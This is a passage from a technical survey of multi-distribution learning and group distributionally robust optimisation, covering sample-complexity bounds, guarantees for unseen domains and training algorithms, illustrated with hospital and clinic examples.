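The remaining option is a fixed predictor outside H, but Larsen and colleagues show that finding a good one can be computationally hard, even if the learner knows every domain exactly and ERM is easy. Their proof uses pairs of domains with the same patients, who are all ill in one domain and all healthy in the other. A predictor that calls a fraction q of these patients ill has errors of 1 − q and q on the two domains, so its worst error is 1/2 only if it calls exactly half of them ill. Tossing a coin for each patient achieves an expected error of 1/2 on every pair. To match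 this, a fixed predictor has to split many overlapping sets of patients evenly, and even deciding whether an approximately even split exists is NP-hard in general. Therefore, unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms, any method that always finds a near-optimal fixed predictor takes more than polynomial time, either to train the predictor or to use it.

These domains give opposite labels to the same patients. Larsen and colleagues prove that the difficulty disappears if the number of possible inputs is finite and the probability of each label, given the input, is the same in every domain. For each input, their method draws a hypothesis at random and permanently fixes that hypothesis's answer. In the two-hospital example, the resulting predictor would always follow J for some patients and K for others. Over many different patients, the effects of the random draws average out.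 They might not average out for a few very common inputs whose labels are predictable, so the method uses extra examples to find the more common label for each of those. This adds only about n/ε² examples, so the total is still about (d + n)/ε².

The condition on labels holds for hospitals that differ only in their mix of patients. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether, without this condition, a method with unlimited computing time could find a good fixed predictor from so few examples.

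### Label noise makes testing expensive

A perfect hypothesis allows the fast rate of (d + n)/ε. On a single domain, a fast rate is still possible with a moderate amount of random noise in the labels. Suppose H contains a function f* such that, for every input, the label differs from f* with probability at most η < 1/2 (here η is a noise level, not a step size). ERM then needs about d/(ε(1 − 2η)) examples, which is proportional to 1/ε.

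Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, show that this fails for several domains. They assume that all domains share the same f*, that the learner knows an upper bound on the noise in each, and that it may return a different predictor for each domain. Even with these advantages, and with a noise level of exactly 1/4 everywhere, any method needs on the order of

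d/ε + n · min(1/ε², d/ε)

examples in the worst case. With d = 100, n = 50 and ε = 0.05, this is 22,000, whereas (d + n)/ε is 3,000.

The extra examples are needed to test candidate hypotheses. Without noise, a good hypothesis makes no mistakes, so a single mistake at a hospital is enough to reject a candidate as imperfect. With 25% noise, the learner has to tell an error of 0.25 from one of 0.30, which takes about 1/ε² examples. It could instead learn f* from that hospital's data alone, which takes d/ε examples. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that the learner cannot avoid this choice, because any method that solves the learning problem can also serve as a test with only about n/ε further examples. If d is smaller than 1/ε, collaboration reduces the number of examples by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

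Their algorithms match this bound up to logarithmic factors when the target is either the known noise level or the worst noise level across domains. A stricter target is to come within ε of the best possible error on each domain without knowing that error. For noise bounds up to 0.49, this target adds a term of order n√d/ε to the lower bound. The new term exceeds the testing term n/ε² when d is larger than 1/ε².

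### Choosing which patients to label

Hospitals often have many records but few confirmed diagnoses. An active learner can view unlabelled records without limit and requests labels only for the ones it selects. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, count only the requested labels. Their basic method keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible and requests labels only for patients on whom those hypotheses disagree. Each phase rules out more hypotheses, so the region of disagreement shrinks.

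The number of labels this saves depends on the disagreement coefficient θ. All the hypotheses that each differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of patients may together differ from it on a larger fraction, counting every patient on whom at least one of them differs. θ is the largest ratio of this combined fraction to r, for r above some minimum. For cut-off rules with evenly spread readings, these hypotheses are the cut-offs slightly above or below the best one. Together they differ from it on at most a fraction 2r of patients, so θ is at most 2. For some other classes, θ can be as large as 1/ε.

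With θ now the largest coefficient over the n domains, Zhang and Zhou prove two bounds, both up to logarithmic factors:

- If ε ≥ 100u, about θ(d + n) ln(1/ε) labels are enough.
- If ε < 100u, about θ(d + n)(ln(1/ε) + u²/ε²) + nu/ε² labels are enough.

They also improve the bound to (d + n)(u + ε)/ε² for learners that cannot choose which patients to label. The leading terms for d = 100, n = 50, ε = 0.01 and θ = 2 are as follows.

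| Universal error u | Labels without selection | Labels with selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.05 | 90,000 | 34,000 |

With u = 0.05, the term nu/ε² accounts for 25,000 of the 34,000 labels, which are again used for testing. Zhang and Zhou prove that no learner that returns a member of H can avoid this term, however it selects patients. The earlier bounds in Rittler and Chaudhuri's *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) contained the product dn, and could exceed the number of labels needed without selection when θ was large.

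### What the learner gives up

Adaptive sampling produces a predictor, but not a reliable estimate of every hypothesis's error on every domain. Peng notes that estimating all these errors accurately still takes on the order of dn/ε² examples. In Zhang and colleagues' method, a hospital whose weight stays low contributes few records, and the pool gives accurate error estimates for the mixtures that arise in the game, but not for each hospital. If doctors later want to know which other hypotheses are acceptable at every hospital, perhaps because one uses a cheaper blood test, they may have to collect much more data.

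The guarantee is also limited to the observed domains and mixtures of them. Theorem 4.1 does not extend it to new draws from P, because it applies only to members of H that do well on every observed domain. In the two-hospital example, J and K each fail at one hospital, and their random combination is not in H. One could apply the same proof to a larger class that contains such combinations, but that class may have a higher domain shattering dimension, and the bound would then require more domains.

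Dwork and colleagues show that, on arbitrary new domains, matching the worst of the hypotheses that have error at most β on every observed domain can take on the order of dn examples. They give an exception for classes that contain every majority vote of their hypotheses. In such a class, if β > 2u, the vote from the game has error at most β on every observed domain. It is therefore one of the hypotheses that the learner has to match, and about d + n examples are enough.

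If more domains are available from P, the learner can test the finished predictor on them. The predictor is fixed by then, even if it is randomised, so the number of domains needed does not depend on d or G. If its expected error is at most τ on each of 59 fresh domains, then with 95% confidence its bad-domain rate is at most 5%.

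## What can be promised when the domains are not a random sample?

So far, every guarantee for unseen domains has assumed that the new domain comes from the same meta-distribution P as the observed ones. If the observed domains are all research hospitals, a rural clinic may not come from P.

Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020) posed this problem with a medical example in *Representation via Representations*. Two hospitals whose tools work less well on each other's patients could combine their data, but there will always be another hospital that contributed no data, such as one serving a small community far from any research centre. Deng and colleagues treat this as a question of fairness because they want remote patients to benefit from publicly funded research too.

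Their own method trains neural networks against each other. One network re-encodes each patient's record, and another learns to predict from the encoded record which hospital the patient came from. The first network is trained to make this prediction inaccurate while still allowing accurate diagnosis.

Their guarantee for unseen domains still assumes a distribution over domains, and also that every possible domain lies close to one with probability at least p. With enough data, the error on any domain is then at most about 2/p times the average error on the observed domains, plus an allowance for the distance between neighbouring domains. The factor is 2/p because a domain with probability p will very probably make up at least p/2 of a large sample, so its error can be at most 2/p times the average. If p = 0.1 and the average error is 0.01, the bound is 0.20 plus the allowance. The theorem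 gives no guarantee for a clinic that differs from every hospital with probability at least p.

Deng and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. On synthetic data with a signal common to all domains, accuracy on a new domain rose from 90.6% with four training domains to 95.6% with ten. But a classifier trained with the method to tell giraffes from elephants in photographs, paintings and cartoons classified only 54.3% of sketches correctly. Two rival methods did slightly worse.

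### Why there is no absolute guarantee

Suppose a clinic sees only one type of patient, which no observed hospital has ever treated. Suppose also that H contains two hypotheses that make no errors at any observed hospital and differ only on the clinic's patients. One predicts that these patients are ill, and the other predicts that they are healthy.

The clinic's patients may all be ill or all be healthy. In either case, some hypothesis in H is perfect everywhere, and the data from the observed hospitals look the same. A predictor's error rates at the clinic in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. More hospitals of the same kind or more records from each would not help. Assuming that a universally good hypothesis exists does not help either, because that hypothesis is different in each case and the learner cannot tell which case holds.

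### Matching the worst surviving hypothesis

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu therefore replace the absolute goal with a comparative one. Each observed domain rules out the hypotheses whose error there exceeds β, and the survivors form the strict benchmark set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's predictor ĥ must satisfy

err(ĥ, D′) ≤ max over h in the benchmark set of err(h, D′) + s, for every domain D′,

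where s is a small slack. The predictor may lie outside H. The only assumption is that H contains a universal hypothesis h*, with error at most u on every observed domain, where u is less than β. This hypothesis may fail on D′.

If β = u and the learner knows every observed domain exactly, any survivor could be the hypothesis that works everywhere, and the learner has no reason from the data to prefer one to another. A learner that picks one of them can therefore promise no better than the error of the worst survivor.

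The goal still leaves the learner a free choice only where the survivors disagree. D′ can be any domain, including one that consists of a single type of patient, so if all the survivors give the same answer for that type, the learner must give it too.

The cut-off rules from the earlier hospital example show how much the guarantee depends on the observed domains. A cut-off c has error |c − t|/10 at a hospital whose true value is t. Let β = 0.15.

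| Values of t at the two observed hospitals | Surviving cut-offs | Worst survivor at a clinic with t = 6 | Worst survivor at a clinic with t = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 3.5 to 6.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 5 and 7 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Training on two different hospitals rules out more cut-offs than training on two identical ones. With hospitals at t = 5 and t = 7, the guarantee is strong for a clinic between them and weak for one far outside that range. With two identical hospitals, the guaranteed performance at the distant clinic is worse than that of a coin toss.

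The clinic cannot tell from the hospitals' data alone how strong its guarantee is. Records of its own patients would help, even without diagnoses, because the clinic could use them to measure how often the survivors disagree. If no two survivors disagree on more than 5% of these patients, and one survivor has error 0.10 at the clinic, then none has error above 0.15. But without diagnoses, the clinic has to assume that one survivor has low error there.

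### What the strict benchmark costs

Any member of the benchmark set meets the goal with no slack at all, since its error cannot exceed that of the worst member. Min-max ERM returns such a member if every domain supplies enough examples for the midpoint test described earlier, which separates hypotheses with error at most u from those with error above β. The total number of labelled examples is then, up to logarithmic factors,

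β/(β − u)² · n(d + log(1/δ)).

A β close to u leaves fewer survivors, which strengthens the guarantee but requires more labels. With u = 0.10, the first factor is 20 for β = 0.20 and 300 for β = 0.12.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that no learner can do substantially better on every class of VC dimension d, even if it chooses adaptively which hospital to sample next. The result holds when β, s and δ are below 1/4 and d is at least 10 log n. Min-max ERM is therefore close to optimal for this goal in the worst case.

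The lower bound comes from a search problem. Suppose each patient takes many blood tests, each with a positive or negative result, and each hypothesis in H diagnoses patients by a single test. One test, T, has error 0.10 at every hospital. Each of the others has error 0.25 at one hospital and 0.10 everywhere else. With three hospitals and two tests that are unreliable at each, the errors are as follows.

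| Hospital | Test T | Tests A1 and A2 | Tests B1 and B2 | Tests C1 and C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The learner does not know which test is which. With β = 0.20, T is the only survivor.

At the clinic, every test comes out positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others, and patients are ill exactly when T is positive. T is therefore perfect there, and the learner's error must be at most s, which is below 1/4. Any other test disagrees with T on half the patients, so a predictor with error below 1/4 agrees with T more often than with any other test. Anyone who has such a predictor can work out which test is T.

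Finding T takes data from every hospital. At B and C, the tests A1 and A2 behave exactly like T, so only patients from A can distinguish them from T. If each hospital has M unreliable tests, the learner must search separately among M + 1 candidates at each hospital. One patient gives little information, because a test with error 0.10 and one with error 0.25 usually give the same result.

For M = 1,000, the inequalities in the proof require an average of at least 64 patients per hospital for a 75% chance of success, or about 3,200 patients across 50 hospitals. The number required per hospital grows with log M, and M can be large enough that log M is proportional to d, which makes the total proportional to nd.

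A second construction gives the term n log(1/δ). In it, the learner has narrowed the choice to two tests, one of which is unreliable at a single unknown hospital. To be confident of choosing the reliable one, the learner has to check every hospital thoroughly, because the flaw could be at any of them.

### Why this does not contradict the cheaper rate for known domains

Multi-distribution learning, which aims only at a low error on the observed domains, needs a number of examples proportional to d + n. The blood test example shows how the two results are consistent. With 50 hospitals and 1,000 unreliable tests at each, a learner could pick one of the 50,001 tests at random for each patient, without looking at any records. At any hospital, only about one test in 50 has error 0.25, so the learner's expected error is about 0.103, which is within 0.003 of the error of T.

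A majority vote of all the tests does even better at these hospitals. The tests make their mistakes independently in this construction, so the vote is almost always right. At the clinic, T is always right, but the vote and the random choice are both wrong about half the time. A predictor can therefore do very well at every observed hospital without containing any information about which test is T.

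Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to dn, but theirs is for learners that must return a member of H, and it concerns only the observed domains. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu let the learner return any function, and the difficulty in their result comes from the clinic.

The example also explains the earlier exception for classes that contain every majority vote. If H contained the majority vote of the blood tests, the benchmark would include that vote's error of about one half at the clinic, and the learner would no longer have to find T.

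### Allowing a few failures

The relaxed benchmark set also includes hypotheses whose error exceeds β on some of the observed domains, as long as these make up at most a fraction φ. The learner now has to match the worst member of this larger set, so the guarantee is weaker. For φ between 1/n and 1/4, the number of labelled examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

β/(β − u)² · (1/φ)(d + log(1/δ)).

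The number of domains has dropped out. With φ = 0.04, the factor 1/φ is 25, whether there are 100 hospitals or 10,000.

In the blood-test example, every test other than T is unreliable at only one hospital. If the benchmark allows even one failure, every test qualifies, and the learner can return any of them without collecting data. To make the problem hard again, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu copy each hospital several times. With 100 hospitals and φ = 0.04, they would take 20 different hospitals and include each five times. A test that is unreliable at one of the 20 then fails five times in 100, more than the four failures allowed. The relaxed problem with 100 hospitals therefore needs as many examples as a strict problem with 20.

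The relaxation makes sense if a few of the observed hospitals are anomalous, perhaps because their records are unreliable, but it is harmful if the unusual hospital is the one that most resembles the clinic. Suppose 99 urban hospitals have t = 5 and one rural hospital has t = 7. With β = 0.15, the strict benchmark contains the cut-offs from 5.5 to 6.5, and the worst of them has error 0.15 at a clinic with t = 7. With φ = 0.01, a cut-off can belong to the benchmark even if it fails at the rural hospital, so the benchmark now runs from 3.5 to 6.5 and the worst error at the clinic rises to 0.35.

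### Two ways to find a member of the relaxed benchmark

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu describe two learners that are efficient in different circumstances. Let r be the smallest number of failures that excludes a hypothesis, so r = 5 for 100 hospitals and φ = 0.04. Both learners compare empirical errors with the midpoint (u + β)/2, so unlike min-max ERM they require u and β to be known, or at least chosen.

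One learner tests every subset of r domains:

1. Repeatedly choose a domain at random and draw one labelled example from it.
2. For each subset of r domains, pool a fixed number of the examples that came from that subset.
3. Return any hypothesis whose empirical error is at most the midpoint on every one of these pooled samples.

A hypothesis outside the relaxed benchmark has error above β on at least r domains. Its average error on any r of these domains is also above β, so it fails the test for that subset. The universal hypothesis has an average error of at most u on every subset, so it passes all the tests. Some members of the relaxed benchmark may also fail a test, for example because they are always wrong at one hospital. This does no harm, since the learner needs only one hypothesis that passes every test.

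With 100 hospitals and r = 5, there are about 75 million subsets. This requires few extra labels, because each example counts towards every subset that contains its hospital, and allowing for 75 million tests adds only ln(75 million), or about 18, to the term d + log(1/δ). Computing time may grow much more, but Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu do not address it.

The other learner works with batches:

1. Choose a domain at random and draw a batch of examples from it.
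2. For each hypothesis, record a failure if its empirical error on the batch exceeds the midpoint.
3. After a fixed number of batches, return the hypothesis with the fewest failures.

The batches are large enough that the universal hypothesis rarely fails one. With 100 hospitals and r = 5, it fails at most 0.16% of batches on average, whereas a hypothesis outside the relaxed benchmark fails more than 4%. The number of batches needed to tell these rates apart for all hypotheses at once is roughly proportional to d/φ. Each batch has to come from a single hospital, because examples from many hospitals can only be used to estimate the average error.

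The subset tests need many labels when there are many domains, because the allowance for the number of subsets grows in proportion to n. The number of labels the batches need does not grow with n. If we ignore the constants in the two bounds and set d = 100, u = 0.10, β = 0.20 and φ = 0.04, the subset tests need about a sixth as many labels as the batches with 100 hospitals, but about six times as many with 100,000.

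Neither learner samples adaptively, since both can decide how many examples to take from each hospital before seeing any data. The saving comes entirely from the weaker goal, and rules other than min-max ERM achieve it. The batch learner counts failures but ignores their size, so it may still choose a hypothesis that is wrong about every patient at one hospital.

### When the domains do come from P

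The relaxed benchmark is also useful when the domains are random draws from P. Suppose the universal hypothesis has error at most u on essentially every domain of P. The extension of Theorem 4.1 to hypotheses with a few failures then applies to whichever member of the relaxed benchmark the learner returns. If β is the threshold on the observed domains, the returned hypothesis has error above β + α on a new domain with probability at most φ + C(√(φa) + a), where, as before, a = (G log²(2n) + log(2/δ))/n. The theorem's guarantee and the learner can each fail with probability δ, so the combined guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

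The minimum number of labels for a fixed φ does not depend on n, so observing more domains lowers the bound without requiring more labels. For the min-max ERM procedure of Dwork, Hu and Shao, the total number of labels grows in proportion to n.

For a bad-domain rate of γ, the learner can set φ to a fixed fraction of γ. Both procedures then need a number of domains proportional to G/γ, ignoring logarithms. If the error margins stay fixed, the total number of labels is proportional to Gd/γ for min-max ERM and to d/γ for the relaxed procedure. The relaxed procedure therefore needs fewer labels by roughly a factor of G, which reduces the worst-case total from about d² to about d.

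The drawback is the additive φ in the bound. If φ = 0.01, a = 0.001 and C were 1, the bound would be about 1.4%. More domains would bring it down towards 1% but never below, whereas the bound for min-max ERM goes to zero. Reducing φ to 0.001 would lower this floor to 0.1% but require about ten times as many labels.

The number of domains needed does not fall. Even if the batch learner leaves some hospitals on its list unvisited, the ones it visits are a random sample from P, so the earlier lower bound, of order G/γ, applies to them. A research network could use the relaxed procedure to spend less on diagnoses, but it would still have to recruit as many kinds of hospital.

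### A few labelled patients from the clinic

A clinic that cannot build its own tool may still be able to supply some labelled records. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu ask whether these records would reduce the data needed from the hospitals. Their learner receives the clinic's records at the start and can use them to decide which hospitals to sample.

In the worst case, the records do not help. The lower bounds for both benchmarks remain in force, up to constant factors, until the number of labelled patients from the clinic reaches the order of

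(d + log(1/δ))/s².

With that many patients, ordinary ERM on the clinic's data comes within s of the best error in H, and the hospital data are no longer needed. For d = 100 and s = 0.05, the formula gives about 40,000 patients, ignoring constants. No modest sample size guarantees that the clinic's data can replace a large part of the hospital data.

The proof adds noise to the diagnoses in the blood-test example. For s = 0.05, T is wrong for 30% of the clinic's patients and every other test is wrong for half of them, so each patient's record reveals little about which test is T. If some survivor must be perfect at the clinic, the number of patients needed drops to the order of (d + log(1/δ))/s, or about 2,000. In that case, many patients at the hard clinic are healthy and test negative on everything, so their records don't help identify T.

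These results concern what it takes to match the worst surviving hypothesis, but a small sample from the clinic can still help it do better than that. Suppose the hospitals' data have left 20 hypotheses, of which one is perfect at the clinic and the worst has error 0.5 there. By the bound for finite classes, 60 labelled patients from the clinic are enough to find a hypothesis with error at most 0.1 there, with 95% confidence. The clinic's records cannot in general replace the hospital data that reduced the choice to 20.

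## How is min-max ERM related to distributionally robust optimisation and group DRO?

A clinic that does not come from P can still have an absolute guarantee if its patients are a mixture of the patients at the observed hospitals. This is one case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). In DRO, the learner specifies a set 𝒰 of distributions that it might face after training, and chooses the hypothesis with the smallest expected loss on the worst of them:

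min over h in H of [ max over Q in 𝒰 of E ℓ(h, x, y) ], where (x, y) is a random draw from Q.

The loss ℓ measures how bad the prediction h(x) is when the true label is y. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error. Researchers call 𝒰 the uncertainty set or ambiguity set.

DRO goes back to work on inventories in the 1950s, and Chen, Shi and Soh (2026) still use inventories to motivate it in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*. A shop's records contain few days of very high demand, but running out of stock on such a day is costly. The shop therefore plans for distributions in which those days are more common than in its records.

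### The worst mixture is a single group

Group DRO takes as its uncertainty set all mixtures of the training groups. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the errors on its groups, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Each group is itself a mixture, so the largest error over all mixtures equals the largest error over the n groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use this fact to define the training objective of group DRO as the largest average loss on any group in the training data. If the groups are the observed domains and the loss is the error, min-max ERM minimises the same objective.

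The two-hospital example from the start has 9,000 city records and 1,000 rural ones. Pooled ERM selects a hypothesis V there, and min-max ERM selects a hypothesis W.

| Share of rural patients | Error of V | Error of W |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.125 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.15 |

V is better at clinics where fewer than 12.5% of the patients are rural, and W is better at all others. Both have their largest error on rural patients, and W's error there is smaller, so group DRO chooses W.

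The equivalence holds only if 𝒰 contains each group on its own. If the learner knows that no clinic has more than 12% rural patients, the worst errors are 0.104 for V and 0.106 for W, and DRO chooses V.

Minimising a weighted error with group weights fixed in advance is a different method from min-max ERM. In the earlier example with hypotheses J (errors 0.10 and 0.50), K (0.50 and 0.10) and L (0.35 at both hospitals), min-max ERM chooses L. But for any fixed weights, either J or K has a weighted error of at most 0.30, so reweighting never chooses L. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss and the set of models are convex, then under mild conditions some weighting has the group DRO solution among its minimisers. However, finding those weights is no easier than solving the group DRO problem.

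### What other uncertainty sets protect against

Most work on DRO defines the uncertainty set without groups, as the distributions close to the one that produced the training data. Methods differ in how they measure closeness.

| Uncertainty set | What it contains | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of groups | The training groups in any proportions | A change in how common each group is |
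| Worst fraction of examples | Every part of the training population above a chosen size | Failure on a large subgroup that nobody has identified |
| Divergence ball | Moderate reweightings of the training distribution | A change in how common each type of example is |
| Wasserstein ball | Distributions with slightly altered examples | A change in measurements, such as a new laboratory machine |

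The worst-fraction set gives a loss called conditional value at risk. With a fraction of 20%, this is the average loss on the 20% of examples where the model does worst. No subgroup that makes up at least 20% of the population can have a higher average loss.

This protection is weaker than it sounds if the loss is the plain error. V is wrong on 9.5% of the pooled records and W on 10.5%, so their errors on the worst 20% are 0.475 and 0.525. The learner therefore chooses V, as pooled ERM does. The same is true of divergence balls. The worst distribution in such a ball makes the misclassified patients more common, so a hypothesis with fewer mistakes in the pooled data never has a higher worst-case error. These sets can lead to a different choice from pooled ERM if the loss counts some mistakes more heavily than others. Group DRO chooses W because it uses the group labels.

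Enlarging the ball does not help. A divergence ball that contains the rural hospital alone, which is 10% of the data, also contains every other distribution made up of at least 10% of the data. One of these consists entirely of patients whom W misdiagnoses. For the χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far a reweighting departs from the original, the worst-case error in this ball is 1 for W and 0.97 for V. Sagawa and colleagues note more generally that a large ball can make the learner optimise for implausible distributions.

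A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with examples that do not appear in the training data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one into the other. Suppose a hospital's readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the cut-off classifies every patient correctly. Then 10% of patients lie within half a unit of the cut-off. If a new machine moves only these patients' readings just across the cut-off, the error rises from 0 to 0.10, even though the average change over all patients is only 0.025 units.

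Group DRO does not protect against such changes within a group. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) therefore put a Wasserstein ball around each group's distribution and allow all mixtures of the distributions in those balls. Their training method first alters each example to increase its loss, with a penalty for large alterations, and then applies group DRO to the altered data.

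Group DRO can also be too protective, because one group with unreliable records can determine the outcome. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) caps the weight of each group. With a cap of 1/k, the worst mixture weights the k groups with the largest losses equally, so the learner minimises the average of those k losses. Zhang, Bai and colleagues propose the same objective to limit the influence of outlying groups.

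### A guarantee for every mixture of the sources

The equality between worst mixture and worst group concerns true errors, which the learner has to estimate. Mohri and colleagues prove a bound for this case in their work on agnostic federated learning, where "agnostic" means that the learner does not know which mixture of devices or hospitals it will face. They allow any set Λ of mixtures. Suppose domain i supplies mᵢ examples, there are N examples in total, and losses lie between 0 and M. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h and every mixture λ in Λ satisfy

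true loss ≤ estimated loss + 2R(λ) + Mη + M√( s(λ) · ln(K/δ) / (2N) ).

The estimated loss is the average of the domains' empirical losses, weighted by λ. The other terms have the following meanings:

- R(λ) is the Rademacher complexity mentioned earlier, with the domains weighted by λ. It is larger for richer classes.
- K is the number of mixtures in a grid that has a point within distance η of every mixture in Λ. The proof applies a union bound to the grid and adds Mη for the mixtures between its points.
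- s(λ) = N(λ₁²/m₁ + … + λₙ²/mₙ) is the skewness. It equals 1 if the mixture has the same proportions as the training data, and it grows as the proportions diverge.

The ratio N/s(λ) acts as an effective sample size. The figures below are for the two hospitals, with M = 1, η = 0.01, K = 100 and δ = 0.05.

| Share of rural patients | Skewness | Effective sample size | Last term of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
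| 10% | 1 | 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3,600 | 0.032 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 0.062 |

Restricting Λ to mixtures near the training proportions gives a tighter bound, but for fewer clinics.

Mohri and colleagues also suggest a compromise that subtracts a penalty μ(s(λ) − 1) when looking for the worst mixture. With μ = 0.05, the worst mixture for V is about half rural instead of entirely rural. The learner still chooses W here, but the penalised objective differs from that of min-max ERM.

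In one of their tests, a model predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. People with a doctorate formed one domain and everyone else formed the other. Only 413 of the 32,561 training examples were people with a doctorate. Minimising the worst loss raised accuracy for this group from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%.

### Domains outside the mixtures

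In the cut-off example with hospitals at t = 5 and t = 7, a cut-off of 6 has error 0.10 at both, and therefore on every mixture of their patients. At a clinic with t = 9, the same cut-off has error 0.30. No mixture of the two hospitals resembles this clinic, because both hospitals label patients with readings between 7 and 9 as ill and the clinic labels them as healthy.

Mohri and colleagues extend their bound to such a clinic by adding M times its distance from the nearest mixture. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. Here the nearest mixture is the hospital with t = 7 alone. The labels differ for 20% of patients, so the distance is 0.40 and, ignoring sampling error, the extended bound on the clinic's error is 0.50. For losses between 0 and M, adding M times half the distance would be enough, and here that gives the exact error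 of 0.30. If the clinic sees only patients of a type that no hospital has treated, the distance is 2 and the bound is useless.

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, separate a difference in patients from a difference in labels. Their bound on an unseen domain's error is the sum of four terms:

- the weighted error on the nearest mixture;
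- the distance between the patients in that mixture and those in the unseen domain;
- the largest such distance between any two observed domains;
- the average disagreement between the two labelling rules.

In the cut-off example, readings have the same distribution everywhere, so both distances are zero. With the hospital at t = 7 as the nearest mixture, the bound is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, which is exact. But the 0.20 term comes from the clinic's labels, which the learner does not have.

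Albuquerque and colleagues train a network to encode the data so that the observed domains are hard to tell apart, which reduces the distance between them. If the labelling rule is the same everywhere and the unseen domain is an exact mixture of the observed ones, this distance is unnecessary in the bound, because the error on the unseen domain is a weighted average of the observed errors. Their method can therefore only help with domains outside the mixtures, and the bound limits the error there only if the labels agree.

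A domain can also fall outside the mixtures because of a change within a group. Suppose W's error on city patients is 0.10 because it makes no errors on the younger 80% and has an error of 0.50 on the older 20%. W's error is then 0.50 at a city clinic that treats only older patients, although it is at most 0.15 on every mixture of city and rural patients.

### How group DRO trains a model

Min-max ERM is a rule for choosing a hypothesis, but the rule does not tell anyone how to search a class with millions of parameters. Sagawa and colleagues give a practical algorithm. It keeps a weight for each group, initially 1/n, and repeats these steps:

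1. Pick one of the n groups uniformly at random and draw a labelled example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size and the loss is that of the current model on the example, and rescale the weights.
3. Change the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on this example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose the two groups are rural and city patients with equal weights, η = 0.5, and the first example is a rural patient with a loss of 0.7. The rural weight rises from 0.50 to 0.59, and the parameter change is 0.59 times the usual size. If a city patient with a loss of 0.1 comes next, the rural weight falls only to 0.57.

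This is a version of the two-player game used for multi-distribution learning, but the model takes one small step per round instead of refitting to the weighted data. Its running time is therefore within 5% of that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks.

The known convergence rates require a loss that is convex in the parameters, so the loss at the average of two parameter settings is at most the average of their losses. Logistic regression satisfies this, but neural networks generally do not. Let ω be the optimisation error, the amount by which the model's worst-group loss exceeds the smallest possible. The table shows the leading terms for the number of examples needed, without constants.

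| Method | Examples needed | n = 50, ω = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | n² log n / ω² | 980,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | n log n / ω² | 20,000 |
| Soma and colleagues | n / ω² | 5,000 |

The extra factor of n in the top row comes from uniform sampling. Each example gives information about only one group, so an unbiased estimate of all n losses requires multiplying the observed loss by n, which makes the estimate very noisy. Soma and colleagues instead draw the group according to the current weights, so the worst groups supply more examples. Zhang and colleagues do the same in one of their algorithms. In another, they draw an example from every group at each step, which takes far fewer steps but about the same total number of examples.

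The constants in the proven bounds greatly increase the number of examples required. If the loss is at most 1, and the product of its gradient bound and the size of the parameter space is also 1, then for n = 50 and ω = 0.1 the guarantee of Zhang and colleagues requires about 980,000 examples, and that of Sagawa and colleagues requires about 49 million.

Soma and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least order n/ω² examples in the worst case. In their hard problem, one of n − 1 similar groups may have a loss about ω higher. Detecting this takes about 1/ω² examples from that group, and the learner does not know which group to check.

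It is less certain whether their own algorithm reaches this limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that the proof compares the model with group weights fixed in advance, whereas the worst group depends on the model that training produces. They found a related gap in the original proof for Haghtalab and colleagues' method of reusing a batch of examples over many rounds, and Haghtalab and colleagues then changed the method. The proof of the rate n log n/ω² accounts for this dependence, so the disagreement affects only a logarithmic factor. In Soma and colleagues' experiments with linear models, both of their algorithms converged faster than Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm, and the advantage grew with the number of groups.

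### A guarantee without convexity

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a single artificial neuron, one of the simplest non-convex models. The neuron applies a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, to a weighted sum of its inputs. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the label, and the labels may contain arbitrary errors.

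Let OPT be the worst-group loss of the best neuron. Cao and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose parameters w satisfy

‖w − w*‖² ≤ C · OPT + s,

where w* are the best neuron's parameters, C is a constant greater than 1, and s is a slack that the learner chooses. With k input features, this takes on the order of k/s² examples from each group, ignoring logarithms. The inputs in every group must rarely take extreme values, and they must vary enough in every direction. Under these conditions, neurons with similar parameters make similar predictions in every group, so the worst-group loss also has a bound of this form, with a different constant.

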